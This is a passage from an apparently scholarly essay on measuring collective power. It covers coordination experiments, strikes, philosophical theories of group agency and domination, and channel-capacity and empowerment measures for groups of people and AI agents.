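Groups can also try to bind their members, but they must first agree on how. Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), gave each person 10 units, multiplied whatever people contributed by 2.4 and divided the result equally among the group. Before contributing, people could volunteer to commit all 10 units. The commitment took effect only if all the volunteers then voted for it, and it cost each of them 1 unit. If all eight members commit, each gets 23 units. If seven commit and the eighth contributes nothing, the seven get 20 each and the eighth gets 31.

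Most participants favoured going ahead when nearly everyone had volunteered, since 20 units is twice what they would have if nobody contributed. A minority objected, and a larger group was more likely to include an objector. Groups of eight or twelve almost never reached a binding agreement, although groups of four sometimes did. Requiring a majority instead of unanimity would prevent a single objector from blocking an agreement, but it would bind some people to commitments they had voted against.

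Letting people punish each other can raise or lower a group's earnings. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran games with 7,100 participants under 360 sets of conditions, half of which allowed players to pay to fine each other. Fines raised average contributions to the shared fund from 73 to 80 percent of what people had. Once the cost of the fines is included, their effect on the group's earnings ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain. The best predictor of the effect was whether players could communicate, though whether they could see each other's earnings also mattered.

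### From the laboratory to strikes and protests

In the minimum-effort game, a single person can ruin the result for everyone. This exaggerates one difficulty of political action, which can usually succeed even if some people don't take part. If each of a worker's nine colleagues independently has a 90 percent chance of striking, the chance that all nine strike is 39 percent, but the chance that at least six do is 99 percent. The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to the group size at which a strike or protest becomes impossible.

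Experiments also leave out an opponent who tries to stop people from acting together. Players can trust the results on the board, and the most they can lose in a round of Weber's game is 30 cents. An employer or a government can spread false reports, plant informers and punish the first people to act. Communication may then help less than it does in the laboratory, or even endanger people.

Expecting a large turnout may not encourage everyone, either. In *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked Hong Kong university students whether they planned to join an upcoming democracy protest and how many others they expected. A day before the protest, they told a random subset what others were really planning. Students who raised their estimate of the turnout became less likely to go, and those who lowered it became more likely. This is the opposite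 of what we would expect in an assurance problem, and it fits free riding better. The evidence about that protest is strong, but the movement was already established, and people may respond differently when they fear being among the first few to defy a ruler.

The most transferable lesson is that willing people can fail to act because they doubt each other, and that open discussion and visible past success can reduce this doubt. Coordination cost can be divided into six parts. These do not simply add up, because a group that cannot manage one may gain nothing from the resources it puts into the others.

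- Finding others who share the aim, which is harder when people hide their preferences.
- Agreeing on an aim and a plan. Ten workers may all want better conditions but disagree about whether to demand higher pay or shorter hours.
- Creating common knowledge that enough people will act, for example through an open meeting or a published ballot result.
- Making commitments credible, so that people believe the promises they hear. A pledge that takes effect only once seven workers have signed protects the first to sign.
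- Monitoring who keeps to the agreement. This is easy on a picket line and hard in a consumer boycott.
- Bearing reprisals, such as dismissal or arrest, which often fall hardest on those who act first. A strike fund covers part of this cost by replacing lost wages.

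## When a group of people can be said to have power

A workforce that has never gone on strike may still have power over its wages, just as a person on land may still be able to swim. But ten organized workers who have yet to strike differ from ten strangers at a bus stop who could, in principle, overpower the driver. Philosophers and political theorists disagree about what the difference is, and their answers affect what a measure of group power should count.

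### Crowds, teams and group agents

Shoppers who buy less coffee bring down its price, although none of them is trying to and none could do it alone. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) calls such people a multitude. A group agent is much more organized. *Group Agency* (List and Pettit 2011) argues that a body such as a firm or a union can be an agent if its procedures give it reasonably consistent judgements and aims and get its members to act on them. It can then handle situations that nobody planned for, as a union does when an employer makes an unexpected offer. A consumer boycott falls in between, and Lovett and Pettit call its members a team. The members coordinate deliberately, but only for one purpose, and they have no procedure for deciding what to do next.

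Philosophers have several accounts of what turns individuals into a team. Michael Bratman's account in *Shared Intention* (1993) uses only the plans of individuals. On this account, two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, each intends to do so through plans that fit with the other's, and all this is common knowledge between them. They may have different reasons for painting it, but their plans conflict if one is set on red and the other on blue.

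Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together also creates obligations. In *Walking Together* (1990), she describes two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, but she would not be if they merely happened to be going the same way. Gilbert concludes that the two have made a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone. If she is right, a striker who goes back to work early wrongs her colleagues, and knowing this may help the strikers trust each other to hold out.

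In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt wrote that power arises between people when they act together and vanishes when they disperse. On her view, power can't be stored for an emergency the way weapons can. This explains how a movement or a government can collapse so quickly, but it is less helpful for describing workers who could strike and are still at work. An employer who raises wages because he expects a strike is responding to the workers' ability to strike, which exists before anyone walks out. Arendt did also call power a potential, though she denied that it could be measured the way strength can.

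### Power with others and despite others

The sociologist Max Weber associated power with overcoming resistance, whereas Arendt emphasized help from others. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, combines the two. Within a given social setting, an agent's social power is the capacity to bring about

outcomes *O*, with the assistance of agents *X*, despite the resistance of agents *Y*.

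*X* or *Y* may be empty. For a worker who wants better pay, *O* is the raise, *X* is the colleagues who strike with her and *Y* is the employer. She may get the raise with six colleagues if the employer just waits, but need all nine if he can hire replacements. So it makes little sense to ask how much power she has without saying who would help and who would resist. The helpers need not be a team. Abizadeh also includes people who adjust to what they expect of each other without any joint intention, and people whose actions combine without any such adjustment.

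Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this definition turns every power an agent has into a social power. A hermit who can light a fire seems to satisfy it, even though nobody helps or resists. Kolodny proposes removing resistance from the definition, so that social power is the capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of *X*, thereby affecting *Y*. The hermit's power then no longer counts as social, because the fire affects nobody else.

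Abizadeh could reply with a point from *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), that even lifting a boulder depends on other people not being disposed to stop it. This shows how widespread social power is, but Kolodny's version still explains more clearly what makes it social. Resistance still matters for working out how much a group can achieve, even if it is not part of the definition.

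Abizadeh's later paper also explains how people can share in a power when no one person's action changes the outcome. Three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the trunk. Any two could have done it, but none could have done it alone. Because all three push, the victim would have died even if one of them had held back, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them helped to kill him. Abizadeh answers that each push is a necessary part of some set of pushes that was sufficient to kill him.

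The same reasoning applies when all ten workers strike. There are 120 ways to choose seven of them, and each worker belongs to 84 of these sets. Each worker has a share in the group's power over wages, even though her empowerment is 0 bits. But the count is the same for ten close friends as for ten strangers, so it cannot show whether they would manage to strike.

### Cohen's locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described the reverse of a strike, in which each person can do something alone that the group cannot do together. Ten people are in a locked room. Any of them can pick up a key, open the door and leave, but the door lets out only one person and then locks for good. Nobody tries to leave. Each person is free to do so, because none of the others would stop her, but only as long as nobody else leaves first. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. He thought workers under capitalism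 were in a similar position, because any one of them might be able to rise out of the working class, but they could not all do so.

Adding up individual freedoms gives the same total for Cohen's room as for one whose door stays open, because each of the ten people is free to leave in both. Adding up empowerment also gives the same total. If the others stay, each person has 1 bit over whether she spends the night inside, so the sum is 10 bits in either room. But when the door stays open, the ten can produce 1,024 combinations of who leaves and who stays. In Cohen's room they can produce only 11, because either everyone stays or one person leaves. A per-person sum can therefore overstate what people can do together as well as understate it.

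In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt (2020) defends adding up individual freedom and argues that the fault lies in how we define each person's freedom. In republican political theory, people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Republicans call this domination, and their usual example is a slave with a kind master. In the locked room, any prisoner can take away the others' basic freedoms by walking out, and a prisoner can only prevent this by leaving first, which imprisons everyone else. With an open door, nobody has such power over the rest, so the total of individual freedom is higher.

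Schmidt also points out a difficulty in counting the freedom of groups. A person may belong to a social class and a religious community, but she also belongs to the set of people who share her surname, so any count needs a rule for deciding which sets matter. The ten workers alone form 1,023 possible groups, including groups of one, and 176 of these are large enough to win a strike.

The republican reading shows that per-person totals can reflect some collective problems, provided each person's score includes what others could do to them. It does not fully capture what is wrong in Cohen's room. Prisoners who trusted each other completely would have little fear of anyone slipping out, but they could still complain that nine of them can never leave. It also does not explain the strike, because the workers' problem is that they may be unable to count on each other's help.

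### Simpson's challenge to republican freedom

Republicans themselves rely on a form of group power. Pettit argues that a state strong enough to protect citizens from each other could dominate them, unless the people can control it through votes, protests and, as a last resort, revolution. No citizen can do this alone, and the people are not a group agent because they have no reliable way to form consistent aims, so their power must be that of a team. Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that this makes the whole republican theory inconsistent.

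Simpson imagines three masters and a slave whom any two of them could overpower. In one version, the first master is ready to attack but the other two refuse. The slave is plainly at the mercy of those two, because he will be attacked if either changes her mind. In another version, all three refuse. An attack would now require two of them to change their minds, but Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated. It would still be wise for him to flatter them, and his only protection is their good will. Republicans already deny that good will is enough protection when a slave has a single kind master.

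One possible reply is that domination requires a particular person who can interfere at will. Simpson considers a test for this, drawn from Kolodny's work. A person passes if what they want to do would happen with everyone else's will held fixed. When all three masters refuse, none of them passes. But holidaymakers who could rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain also fail, as do three officials who must turn their keys at the same instant to launch a nuclear strike. Each group clearly has the power together. Citizens also fail the test individually with respect to the state. The test holds other people fixed in the same way as the calculation that gave each worker 0 bits.

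Simpson therefore adds a test for groups. A group passes if something would happen when every member wanted to do it by coordinating with the others, with the will of everyone outside the group held fixed. The people pass this test with respect to the state. But the three masters also pass with respect to the slave, and so does any crowd that could overpower a passer-by. Republicans seem to face a choice between denying that the people can control the state and accepting that everyone is dominated by the people around them, and in either case nobody is free.

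Simpson's conclusion would also make coordination capacity hard to measure. If the possibility of coordinating were enough for power, every large enough set of people would already have it, and a union or a free press could not give them more power.

### Lovett and Pettit's reply

Lovett and Pettit respond that people who might form a team do not always have the abilities of one. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the many people who live nearby could overpower her, and two of them may even want to. But to act together, those two must also know that they share this wish and have an obvious way to carry it out, such as a place and time to meet. Strangers normally have neither that knowledge nor an obvious plan, and sounding each other out is risky because most people would be horrified. A capable team, in Lovett and Pettit's terms, is a group that would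 meet these conditions if its members came to want the same thing.

Some groups have power without any planning. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help force him out. They have power over him even when none of them tells him to leave.

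A group's power depends on its aim. A union may be able to bring its members out on strike over pay but not over foreign policy. The people as a whole can act together effectively against an abusive government if civic groups are ready to organize protesters and everyone knows that protesters will find support. This does not mean they can gang up on any individual they choose, because the norms that help them resist a government would turn them against anyone who tried to raise a mob.

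This is a good answer to the claim that every crowd dominates everyone, but it works less well for the three masters, who might need only a short conversation to become a capable team. Lovett and Pettit say that the masters are likely to acquire a power over the slave but do not yet have one. The distinction is coherent, but they accept that this likelihood may give the slave good reason to fear the masters.

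Others treat the ability to become organized as a power in itself. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* (Zheng 2022) defines one kind of solidarity as the collective ability of otherwise powerless people to organize themselves to transform society. By this standard, workers who could easily form a union already have some power, whereas Lovett and Pettit would count only workers who can already act together.

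### Ingham and Lovett's model

In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) use a game to specify more exactly when a group has an ability. Two people want to stop a third from doing something, such as walking freely through town. They choose at the same time whether to contribute to stopping the third person, who then goes ahead unless both have contributed. Each loses *c* by contributing and gains *v* if they succeed, although the full model allows *v* to differ between them. The table shows the payoffs for one of the two.

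| | The other contributes | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| She contributes | *v* − *c* | −*c* |
| She does not | 0 | 0 |

Let *c* be 2 and *v* be 5. This is an assurance problem with two stable outcomes. Either both people contribute and get 3 each, or neither contributes and both get 0. Someone who contributes alone gets −2.

Ingham and Lovett focus on two equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that neither person would gain by departing from alone. In one, each person contributes whenever success is worth at least *c* to both. In the other, neither ever contributes. Raising *v* from 5 to 1,000 does not change the second equilibrium, because someone who contributes alone still gets −2. Each is therefore right to hold back as long as she expects the other to. They fail even though they want the same thing, both know it, and neither can free ride.

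Ingham and Lovett then give two conditions for a group to be able to stop someone from doing something:

1. The person would give way if the members took the necessary joint action.
2. The members would take that action if each of them wanted the result and cared enough about it.

The two people satisfy both conditions in the first equilibrium but fail condition 2 in the second, because they would not act no matter how much they cared. Ingham and Lovett call a group a team if it satisfies both conditions, and a mere multitude if a collective action problem prevents it from satisfying condition 2. Their notion of a team is close to what Lovett and Pettit mean by a capable team.

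Ingham and Lovett disagree with Simpson mainly about what to imagine the group's members wanting. Simpson's test starts with people who already want to coordinate, which assumes away much of the difficulty. Ingham and Lovett start with people who want the result and ask whether they would manage to coordinate.

The two tests lead to different conclusions about one of Simpson's own examples. A Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, draws water from a well that upper castes also use. The villagers could attack him together, but all of them have come to reject caste. Simpson argues that republicans must still call him dominated, because only the villagers' consciences protect him. For Ingham and Lovett, the answer depends on what the villagers believe about each other. If each believes that all the others reject caste, a villager who privately changed his mind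 would expect no support and do nothing, so the Dalit is not dominated. But if people in the area are known to enforce caste rules together, he is dominated even when everyone at the well that day rejects those rules.

A group can have an ability without dominating anyone, because there may be effective checks on its use. People do not ordinarily plan around the possibility that a housemate would be willing to go to prison to keep them indoors. Ingham and Lovett ignore such a possibility if nobody would behave differently once it became common knowledge that the possibility did not exist. Their test also covers harmful abilities. Consumers who can organize a boycott have power over a firm, and Ingham and Lovett mention boycotts of shops that voluntarily desegregated in the civil rights era.

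Christian List and Laura Valentini take a more permissive view of ability in *Freedom as Independence* (2016). According to Ingham and Lovett, they count every possible joint intervention as an ability, whether or not the people involved could overcome their collective action problem. They also prefer to compare the range of possible circumstances in which a person faces no constraint, rather than sort choices into free and unfree. Their approach may help describe how exposed someone is to others, but it is a poor guide to coordination capacity. It would count the ten workers as able to all stay at home whether they formed a union or had their meetings banned. Counting every possibility does give an upper limit on what a group could do if its members had no difficulty coordinating.

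### Applying the test to the ten workers

Ingham and Lovett's game is a special case of a game in which at least *k* of *n* people must contribute. In the strike, *k* is 7 and *n* is 10. Condition 1 holds because the employer raises wages if seven workers strike. Condition 2 depends on what the workers expect of each other. The table shows one worker's payoffs if the raise is worth $2,000 to her and striking costs her $500.

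| Colleagues on strike | She strikes | She works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | −$500 | $0 |
| 6 | $1,500 | $0 |
| 7 to 9 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

An outcome is stable only if nobody strikes or exactly seven people do. There are 120 possible sets of seven, and everyone would prefer to be one of the three who get the raise without striking. Ingham and Lovett think strangers are unlikely to settle on who will strike, so ten unorganized workers probably fail condition 2.

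A union could change this. If strikers shun anyone who works through a successful strike, and a worker would pay $600 to avoid being shunned, working is worth only $1,400 to her once seven others are on strike, so she does better by striking. The only stable outcomes are then no one striking and all ten striking. If the union also holds ballots, and everyone expects the others to follow the result, the ten can all strike whenever they want a raise enough. They have gained this ability even if they are content with their pay and never use it.

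On this account, condition 2 describes coordination capacity. It concerns what would happen if all ten workers wanted something, while individual empowerment concerns what one worker's action would change. A union can therefore give the group a new ability while each worker's empowerment score stays at 0 bits, as long as the calculation assumes the other nine keep working.

A group can also fail condition 2 because of free riding. If striking in the example cost $3,000, shunning worth $600 would not keep all ten workers on strike, however much they wanted the raise, because each would get it anyway once seven others were striking. A strike fund that cut the cost to $500 would give the group an ability it lacked. Cutting the cost further to $100 would not change the test's yes-or-no result, but the workers would then strike for a raise worth just over $100 instead of just over $500. A more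 sensitive measure of coordination capacity could record how much the members must want a result before they will act together to get it.

### Where the test is hard to apply

The greatest difficulty is finding out which equilibrium a group is in. In the two-person game, nobody contributes in either equilibrium as long as success is worth less than *c*. A contented workforce that would strike over a grievance therefore looks the same as one that would never strike. A successful past strike is some evidence that a workforce can act together, but members leave and trust between them can fade.

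Knowing everyone's payoffs is not enough to tell whether a group can act together. When Roberto Weber slowly enlarged groups to twelve people, some reached the best outcome and others the worst, although all of them were playing for the same payoffs. Estimating the chance that a group would act would often be more accurate than saying that it can or cannot.

Whether a group has power may also depend on how its members come to care. Everyone in Ingham and Lovett's basic model knows how much the others care, but in discussing the Dalit's village they imagine each person changing his mind in private. Ten workers who hide their resentment of their pay from each other may be unable to strike over it. But if their employer announces a pay cut to all of them at once, they can see that they share a grievance, and the same ten could be able to strike over the cut.

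Finally, a group may get what it wants without doing anything. Abizadeh gives the example of a government that keeps corporate taxes low because it expects a large company to leave if they rise. The company's owner benefits from this power without making a threat. Similarly, an employer may keep wages high because he expects a strike if they fall. Someone who judged the workers' power by how often they went on strike would conclude that they had none.

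## What channel-capacity measures record when several people act

One person's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from her actions to an outcome. The same calculation can measure a group's empowerment if the input is everyone's actions together. A channel with several senders and one shared output is a multiple-access channel, such as the one from several phones to a single mast. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, applied this model to agents in a shared environment and asked how much coordination adds to what they can do.

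### Total and joint capacity

Suppose two people share a white house, and each sends the painter an order for red or blue. The painter uses the colour they ordered if the orders match and leaves the house white if they differ. Let *A* and *B* be the two orders and *R* the resulting colour. The channel is the rule *p*(*r* | *a*, *b*), which gives the probability of each colour for each pair of orders, and *I*(*A*, *B*; *R*) is the information the orders together carry about the colour.

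Capdepuy and colleagues distinguish two capacities:

total capacity = max *I*(*A*, *B*; *R*) when the choices are independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*)

joint capacity = max *I*(*A*, *B*; *R*) over every possible *p*(*a*, *b*), including correlated choices

Total capacity can never exceed joint capacity, because joint capacity allows independent choices as well as other possibilities, and adding possibilities cannot lower a maximum.

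The painter's rule is deterministic, so the information the orders carry about the colour equals the uncertainty about the colour, *H*(*R*). The table shows the probabilities that achieve each capacity.

| Orders | House | Independent choices | Coordinated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | red | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Both blue | blue | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Different | white | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Capacity** | | **1.5 bits** | **log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits** |

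Information theorists call this case the binary erasure channel. Coordination helps because it makes the three colours equally likely. But the coordinated pair in the table orders different paints a third of the time, which people who cared about the colour would never do on purpose.

Coordination can add more capacity than it uses. In the right-hand column, one order carries about 0.082 bits of information about the other, and capacity rises by about 0.085 bits. *Coordination Capacity* shows that producing such a correlation when one person's order is random requires a message telling the other person what to order. Averaged over many rounds, that message must carry at least as much information as the two orders share.

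Later work found much larger gains. *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2015) studies two senders with a "cooperation facilitator", which receives a limited description of both messages and returns a limited description to each sender. The gain in capacity is large for all but a special class of channels. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (2016) considers any number of senders and identifies channels where the gain at first rises infinitely steeply with the amount of help. In principle, then, a little organizing can bring a large gain, although these results account only for the communication it requires.

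### When coordination adds capacity

Capdepuy and colleagues sort channels into three classes by how the senders affect each other.

In a non-interfering channel, each person controls a separate part of the outcome. Two people with one lamp each can produce four combinations of on and off, so total and joint capacity are both 2 bits. Coordinating their choices can only rule out some of the combinations.

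In a weakly interfering channel, total and joint capacity are also equal, but a shared signal lets people divide the capacity in new ways. The standard example is the exclusive-or channel, which works like a stairway light with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch changes the light. The capacity is 1 bit, and two people who both use their switches unpredictably interfere with each other. They can instead use the date to take turns, with one leaving her switch alone on odd days and the other on even days. Each then controls the light half the time and sends half a bit a day on average.

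In a strongly interfering channel, such as the house, joint capacity is higher than total capacity. The gap is wider if the painter tosses a coin whenever the orders differ. People who coordinate can always send matching orders, so joint capacity is 1 bit. Two independent orders chosen at random differ half the time, and the colour then carries no information about them, so total capacity is half a bit.

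Small changes to a situation can move it from one class to another. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line of tiles, where each tile holds at most one agent and both agents move at the same time. If they run into each other, neither moves. If they head for the same empty tile, one of them gets it at random. The table gives the capacities for a single move.

| Starting position | Left or right only: total and joint | Left, right or stay: total | Left, right or stay: joint |
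|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One tile apart | 2 bits | 2.92 bits | 3 bits |
| Two tiles apart | 2 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The joint capacities in the last column come from counting the arrangements the agents can reach. Agents who start with two tiles between them and may stay put can reach nine arrangements, or 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). With one tile between them, they cannot both take the middle tile, which leaves eight arrangements, or 3 bits. When they start on adjacent tiles, blocked moves leave only six arrangements, or 2.58 bits. Coordination is useful only when the agents might collide, and it adds less than a tenth of a bit.

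In numerical searches, Capdepuy and colleagues sampled a set of about 1.5 million channels with two agents, two actions each and four outcomes, and the largest gain from coordination was a doubling of capacity. Capdepuy (2010) proposed this limit as a conjecture in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, and the example of the painter who tosses a coin reaches it exactly.

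The limit does not hold when people have more options. Suppose the painter offers 16 colours and still paints only if the orders match. There are 17 possible outcomes, counting white, so joint capacity is log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. People who choose independently from a long list rarely match, so they do better to stick to a few colours. Their total capacity stays below 1.6 bits however long the list is. Coordination therefore multiplies capacity by more than 2.5, and longer lists raise that multiple without bound. This case is closer to that of a large group that has to settle on one demand or meeting place out of many.

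### Why separate scores do not add up

A per-person sum gives each sender a separate channel, and the result depends on what the calculation assumes about everyone else. In the stairway light example, if each person knows the position of the other switch, each can decide whether the light is on. Each then has 1 bit and the sum is 2 bits, even though the light has only two states and so can hold only 1 bit. If instead each person sets her switch by tossing a coin and neither sees the other's, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever either of them does, so each has 0 bits and the sum is 0. As Capdepuy points out, the two switches together still carry 1 bit.

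The missing information is called synergy. It is what the two choices carry together, less what each carries alone:

synergy = *I*(*A*, *B*; *R*) − *I*(*B*; *R*) − *I*(*A*; *R*).

Synergy cannot be negative if the choices are independent. The separate contributions then never add up to more than the whole. A sum that treats the other person's action as known errs in the opposite direction, so the combined information lies between the two sums:

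*I*(*A*; *R*) + *I*(*B*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*, *B*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *R* | *B*) + *I*(*B*; *R* | *A*).

The same is true for larger groups. Suppose each of the ten workers tosses a fair coin to decide whether to strike, and wages rise if at least seven do. Of the 1,024 combinations of choices, 176 include at least seven strikers, so the chance of a raise is 17.2 percent, and the uncertainty about whether wages rise is 0.66 bits.

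One worker may be unable to predict what the other nine will do. If she strikes, the raise requires at least six of them to strike too, which happens in 130 of 512 cases, or 25.4 percent. If she works, it requires at least seven, which happens in 46 of 512 cases, or 9.0 percent. The uncertainty about wages is 0.817 bits if she strikes and 0.436 bits if she works, an average of 0.627 if she is equally likely to do either. When her choice is unknown, the uncertainty is 0.662 bits, so her choice carries 0.662 − 0.627 = 0.035 bits of information about wages. Changing her probability of striking barely increases this, so her empowerment is about 0.035 bits.

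If she knows what the other nine will do, her channel capacity is 1 bit when exactly six of them strike and 0 bits otherwise. Exactly six strike in 84 of 512 cases, so her average capacity is 0.164 bits.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of ten separate scores, colleagues unpredictable | about 0.35 bits |
| Information in all ten choices together | 0.66 bits |
| Sum of ten separate scores, colleagues' choices known | 1.64 bits |

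The workers, the rule and the behaviour are the same in every row, but the highest figure is more than four times the lowest. It also exceeds 1 bit, the most information a yes-or-no outcome can hold.

If the calculation treats the others' choices as fixed, the sum can also change greatly while the group's options stay the same. Suppose wages rise only if all ten workers strike. When nobody is striking, no worker can get the raise by walking out, and the sum is 0 bits. When all ten are striking, any one of them can lose the raise for everybody by going back to work, so the sum is 10 bits, one for each worker's veto over the same raise. If a single striker is enough to win the raise, the sum is instead 10 bits when nobody is striking and 0 bits when all ten are. Under either rule, the ten workers' joint capacity is 1 bit, however many of them are striking.

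### Steering an outcome and randomizing over it

Total and joint capacity avoid the double counting, but neither distinguishes an organized workforce from an unorganized one in the seven-of-ten strike. Joint capacity is 1 bit, because the ten could toss one coin and all strike on heads. Total capacity is also 1 bit, because if each worker independently strikes with a probability of about 64.5 percent, the chance that at least seven strike is one half, and wages are as uncertain as they can be. A simpler way to reach 1 bit is for six workers to always strike, three to always work and the tenth to toss a coin.

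The two capacities are equal for every yes-or-no outcome that a group's choices fully determine. If people change their choices one at a time until a no becomes a yes, one person's change must flip the result. If everyone else's choices stay fixed at that point and that person chooses between the two options by coin toss, the outcome carries 1 bit without any coordination. Many politically important outcomes have this form, including whether enough workers join a strike and which of two candidates wins an election.

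Members of a union can get a raise if they want one, or keep working if they prefer. Ten strangers with biased coins get the raise half the time, whether they want it or not. Capacity is 1 bit for both groups because it measures only how much the outcome could vary with people's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about individuals, describing the behaviour that achieves capacity as "a randomisation device".

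They also show that capacity can badly mislead an AI assistant. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three moves to reach it. Under one setting of the assistant, she can flip any of seven switches unrelated to her goals, but she cannot reach any of the goals. Under the other, the switches are frozen and she can reach any of the four goals. Her empowerment is 9 bits under the first setting and about 3.7 bits under the second. The example is artificial, but it requires only an environment with many more things to change than anyone cares about, and most real environments are like that.

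Capdepuy and colleagues tried to detect coordination by separating what people contribute themselves from what they take from a shared plan. They added a common signal *C*, which both agents can see, and measured *I*(*A*, *B*; *R* | *C*), the information that the actions add once the signal is known. But they proved that the maximum of this measure is the total capacity. Given any signal, the agents choose independently, so the problem is the same as if there were no signal.

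This adjustment makes matters worse for a disciplined union. Suppose all ten workers always do what the strike ballot decides. Anyone who knows the ballot result knows what each worker will do, so the walkout adds 0 bits, even though the members get the raise whenever they vote for it. Counting the votes as the workers' actions would be fairer, since they determine the ballot result. But if seven votes are enough to call a strike, this leads back to the original rule, with 1 bit of total and joint capacity.

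Joint capacity is more informative when a group can bring about many different outcomes. In Cohen's locked room, only one of ten people can ever leave. The per-person sum is the same as for a room with an open door, but the joint capacity is about 3.5 bits instead of 10, because only 11 combinations of who leaves and who stays are possible instead of 1,024. However, joint capacity would be the same for ten friends as for ten strangers, because the maximum assumes that they can correlate their actions in any way they like.

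### Methods for larger groups

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a different model, the interference channel, in which each agent tries to control only its own future. The other agents' actions count as noise. In the simplest case, with one action and one quantity to control, an agent's empowerment is

½ log₂(1 + signal / noise).

If the signal has a strength of 3 and the background noise a strength of 1, the channel capacity is 1 bit. If another agent's actions add 2 units of noise, it falls to half a bit. The full method approximates the agents' surroundings with linear equations and gives each agent a limited budget of effort. The agents take turns spreading that budget over the actions that most affect their own futures, given the noise from the others. The process stops when no agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

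The method produces recognizable social patterns. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each pendulum acted to keep its own empowerment high. When one was much stronger, it swung upright and held the other down. When they were similarly strong, both could swing upright, but each usually had less empowerment there than a dominant pendulum had. If the right-hand pendulum acted to raise the left-hand one's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand one needed less strength to swing upright.

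Another simulation had 125 agents that tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours, like birds in a flock. As the flock aligned, the agents' average empowerment fell, because each had less control over its own heading. When the agents acted to keep their individual empowerment high, they never agreed on a direction and split into two streams moving in opposite directions. This makes sense if the aim is to preserve each agent's freedom to turn. But average empowerment works less well as a measure of group power, because a group that had chosen a direction together would score as low as one that somebody had herded.

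Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, go to the other extreme and treat the group as a single agent. Their joint empowerment is the capacity of the channel from everyone's actions together to the next state of the world:

*E*ᴶ(*s*) = max *I*(*S*′; *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ | *s*),

where *s* is the current state, *S*′ is the next one and the maximum is over the agents' joint behaviour. It is an upper bound on the empowerment of every individual in the group.

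Van der Heiden and colleagues gave AI agents joint empowerment as an extra reward, so that the agents would respond to their partners instead of relying on them to behave as they did in training. In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Agents trained by a standard method succeeded in 80.5 percent of episodes, with a collision rate of 53.3 percent. With the extra reward, they succeeded in 95.9 percent, and the collision rate fell to 13.3 percent. In a driving simulation with three cars, the collision rate at junctions fell from 12.7 to 5.6 percent.

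These results are good evidence that joint empowerment discourages agents from crowding each other, since the score is low wherever they have little room to move. They are weaker evidence that joint empowerment measures a group's power, because the agents trained together with access to each other's observations and so avoided most of the difficulties of coordinating. For the ten workers, joint empowerment over wages would be 1 bit with or without a union.

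A per-person sum can still reward cooperation when cooperating moves people to places where each has more options. Capdepuy simulated two climbers on a mountain with six levels. A climber at the top can descend to any level in one step, so empowerment is highest there. An attempt to climb one level succeeds 10 percent of the time alone and 70 percent of the time with help from a climber just above. When Capdepuy searched for behaviour that raised each climber's own score in turn, the search cycled through solutions such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits per climber. When the search maximized the sum of the two scores, it usually reached 1.55 bits each, with the climbers closely coordinating their actions.

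This counts against the strong claim that no per-person sum can reflect a change in people's ability to act together. The climbers' sum rises because helping each other gives both more choices of their own. A strike could similarly raise the workers' sum if the calculation extended beyond wages to what each worker could do with the extra money. The sum would then reflect the results of organizing, but only if its model of the workers' behaviour predicted that they would strike.

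## Goal-based measures that add up individual power

Channel capacity measures how much people can vary an outcome, whether or not anyone wants the variation. Heitzig and Potham instead start from the goals a person might have and ask how likely she would be to reach each one. They combine these probabilities into a score for each person, then combine the scores into a total for the population. Their measure therefore adds up individual power, though in a more elaborate way than plain addition.

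### From one person's goals to a population's total

The first step is goal-attainment capability, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if she pursued it. A goal can be any condition of the world, such as higher wages or an open door. The AI models how people would behave for each goal they might have, including their mistakes, habits and social norms, rather than guessing which goals she has. Goals that take longer to reach normally count for less, but the examples below leave out this discount.

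The second step combines her capabilities into her individual power:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where *C*(*g*) is her capability for goal *g*, the sum runs over all the goals she might have, and ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. Someone who can reach any one of *k* goals for certain scores log₂ *k*, as she would with empowerment.

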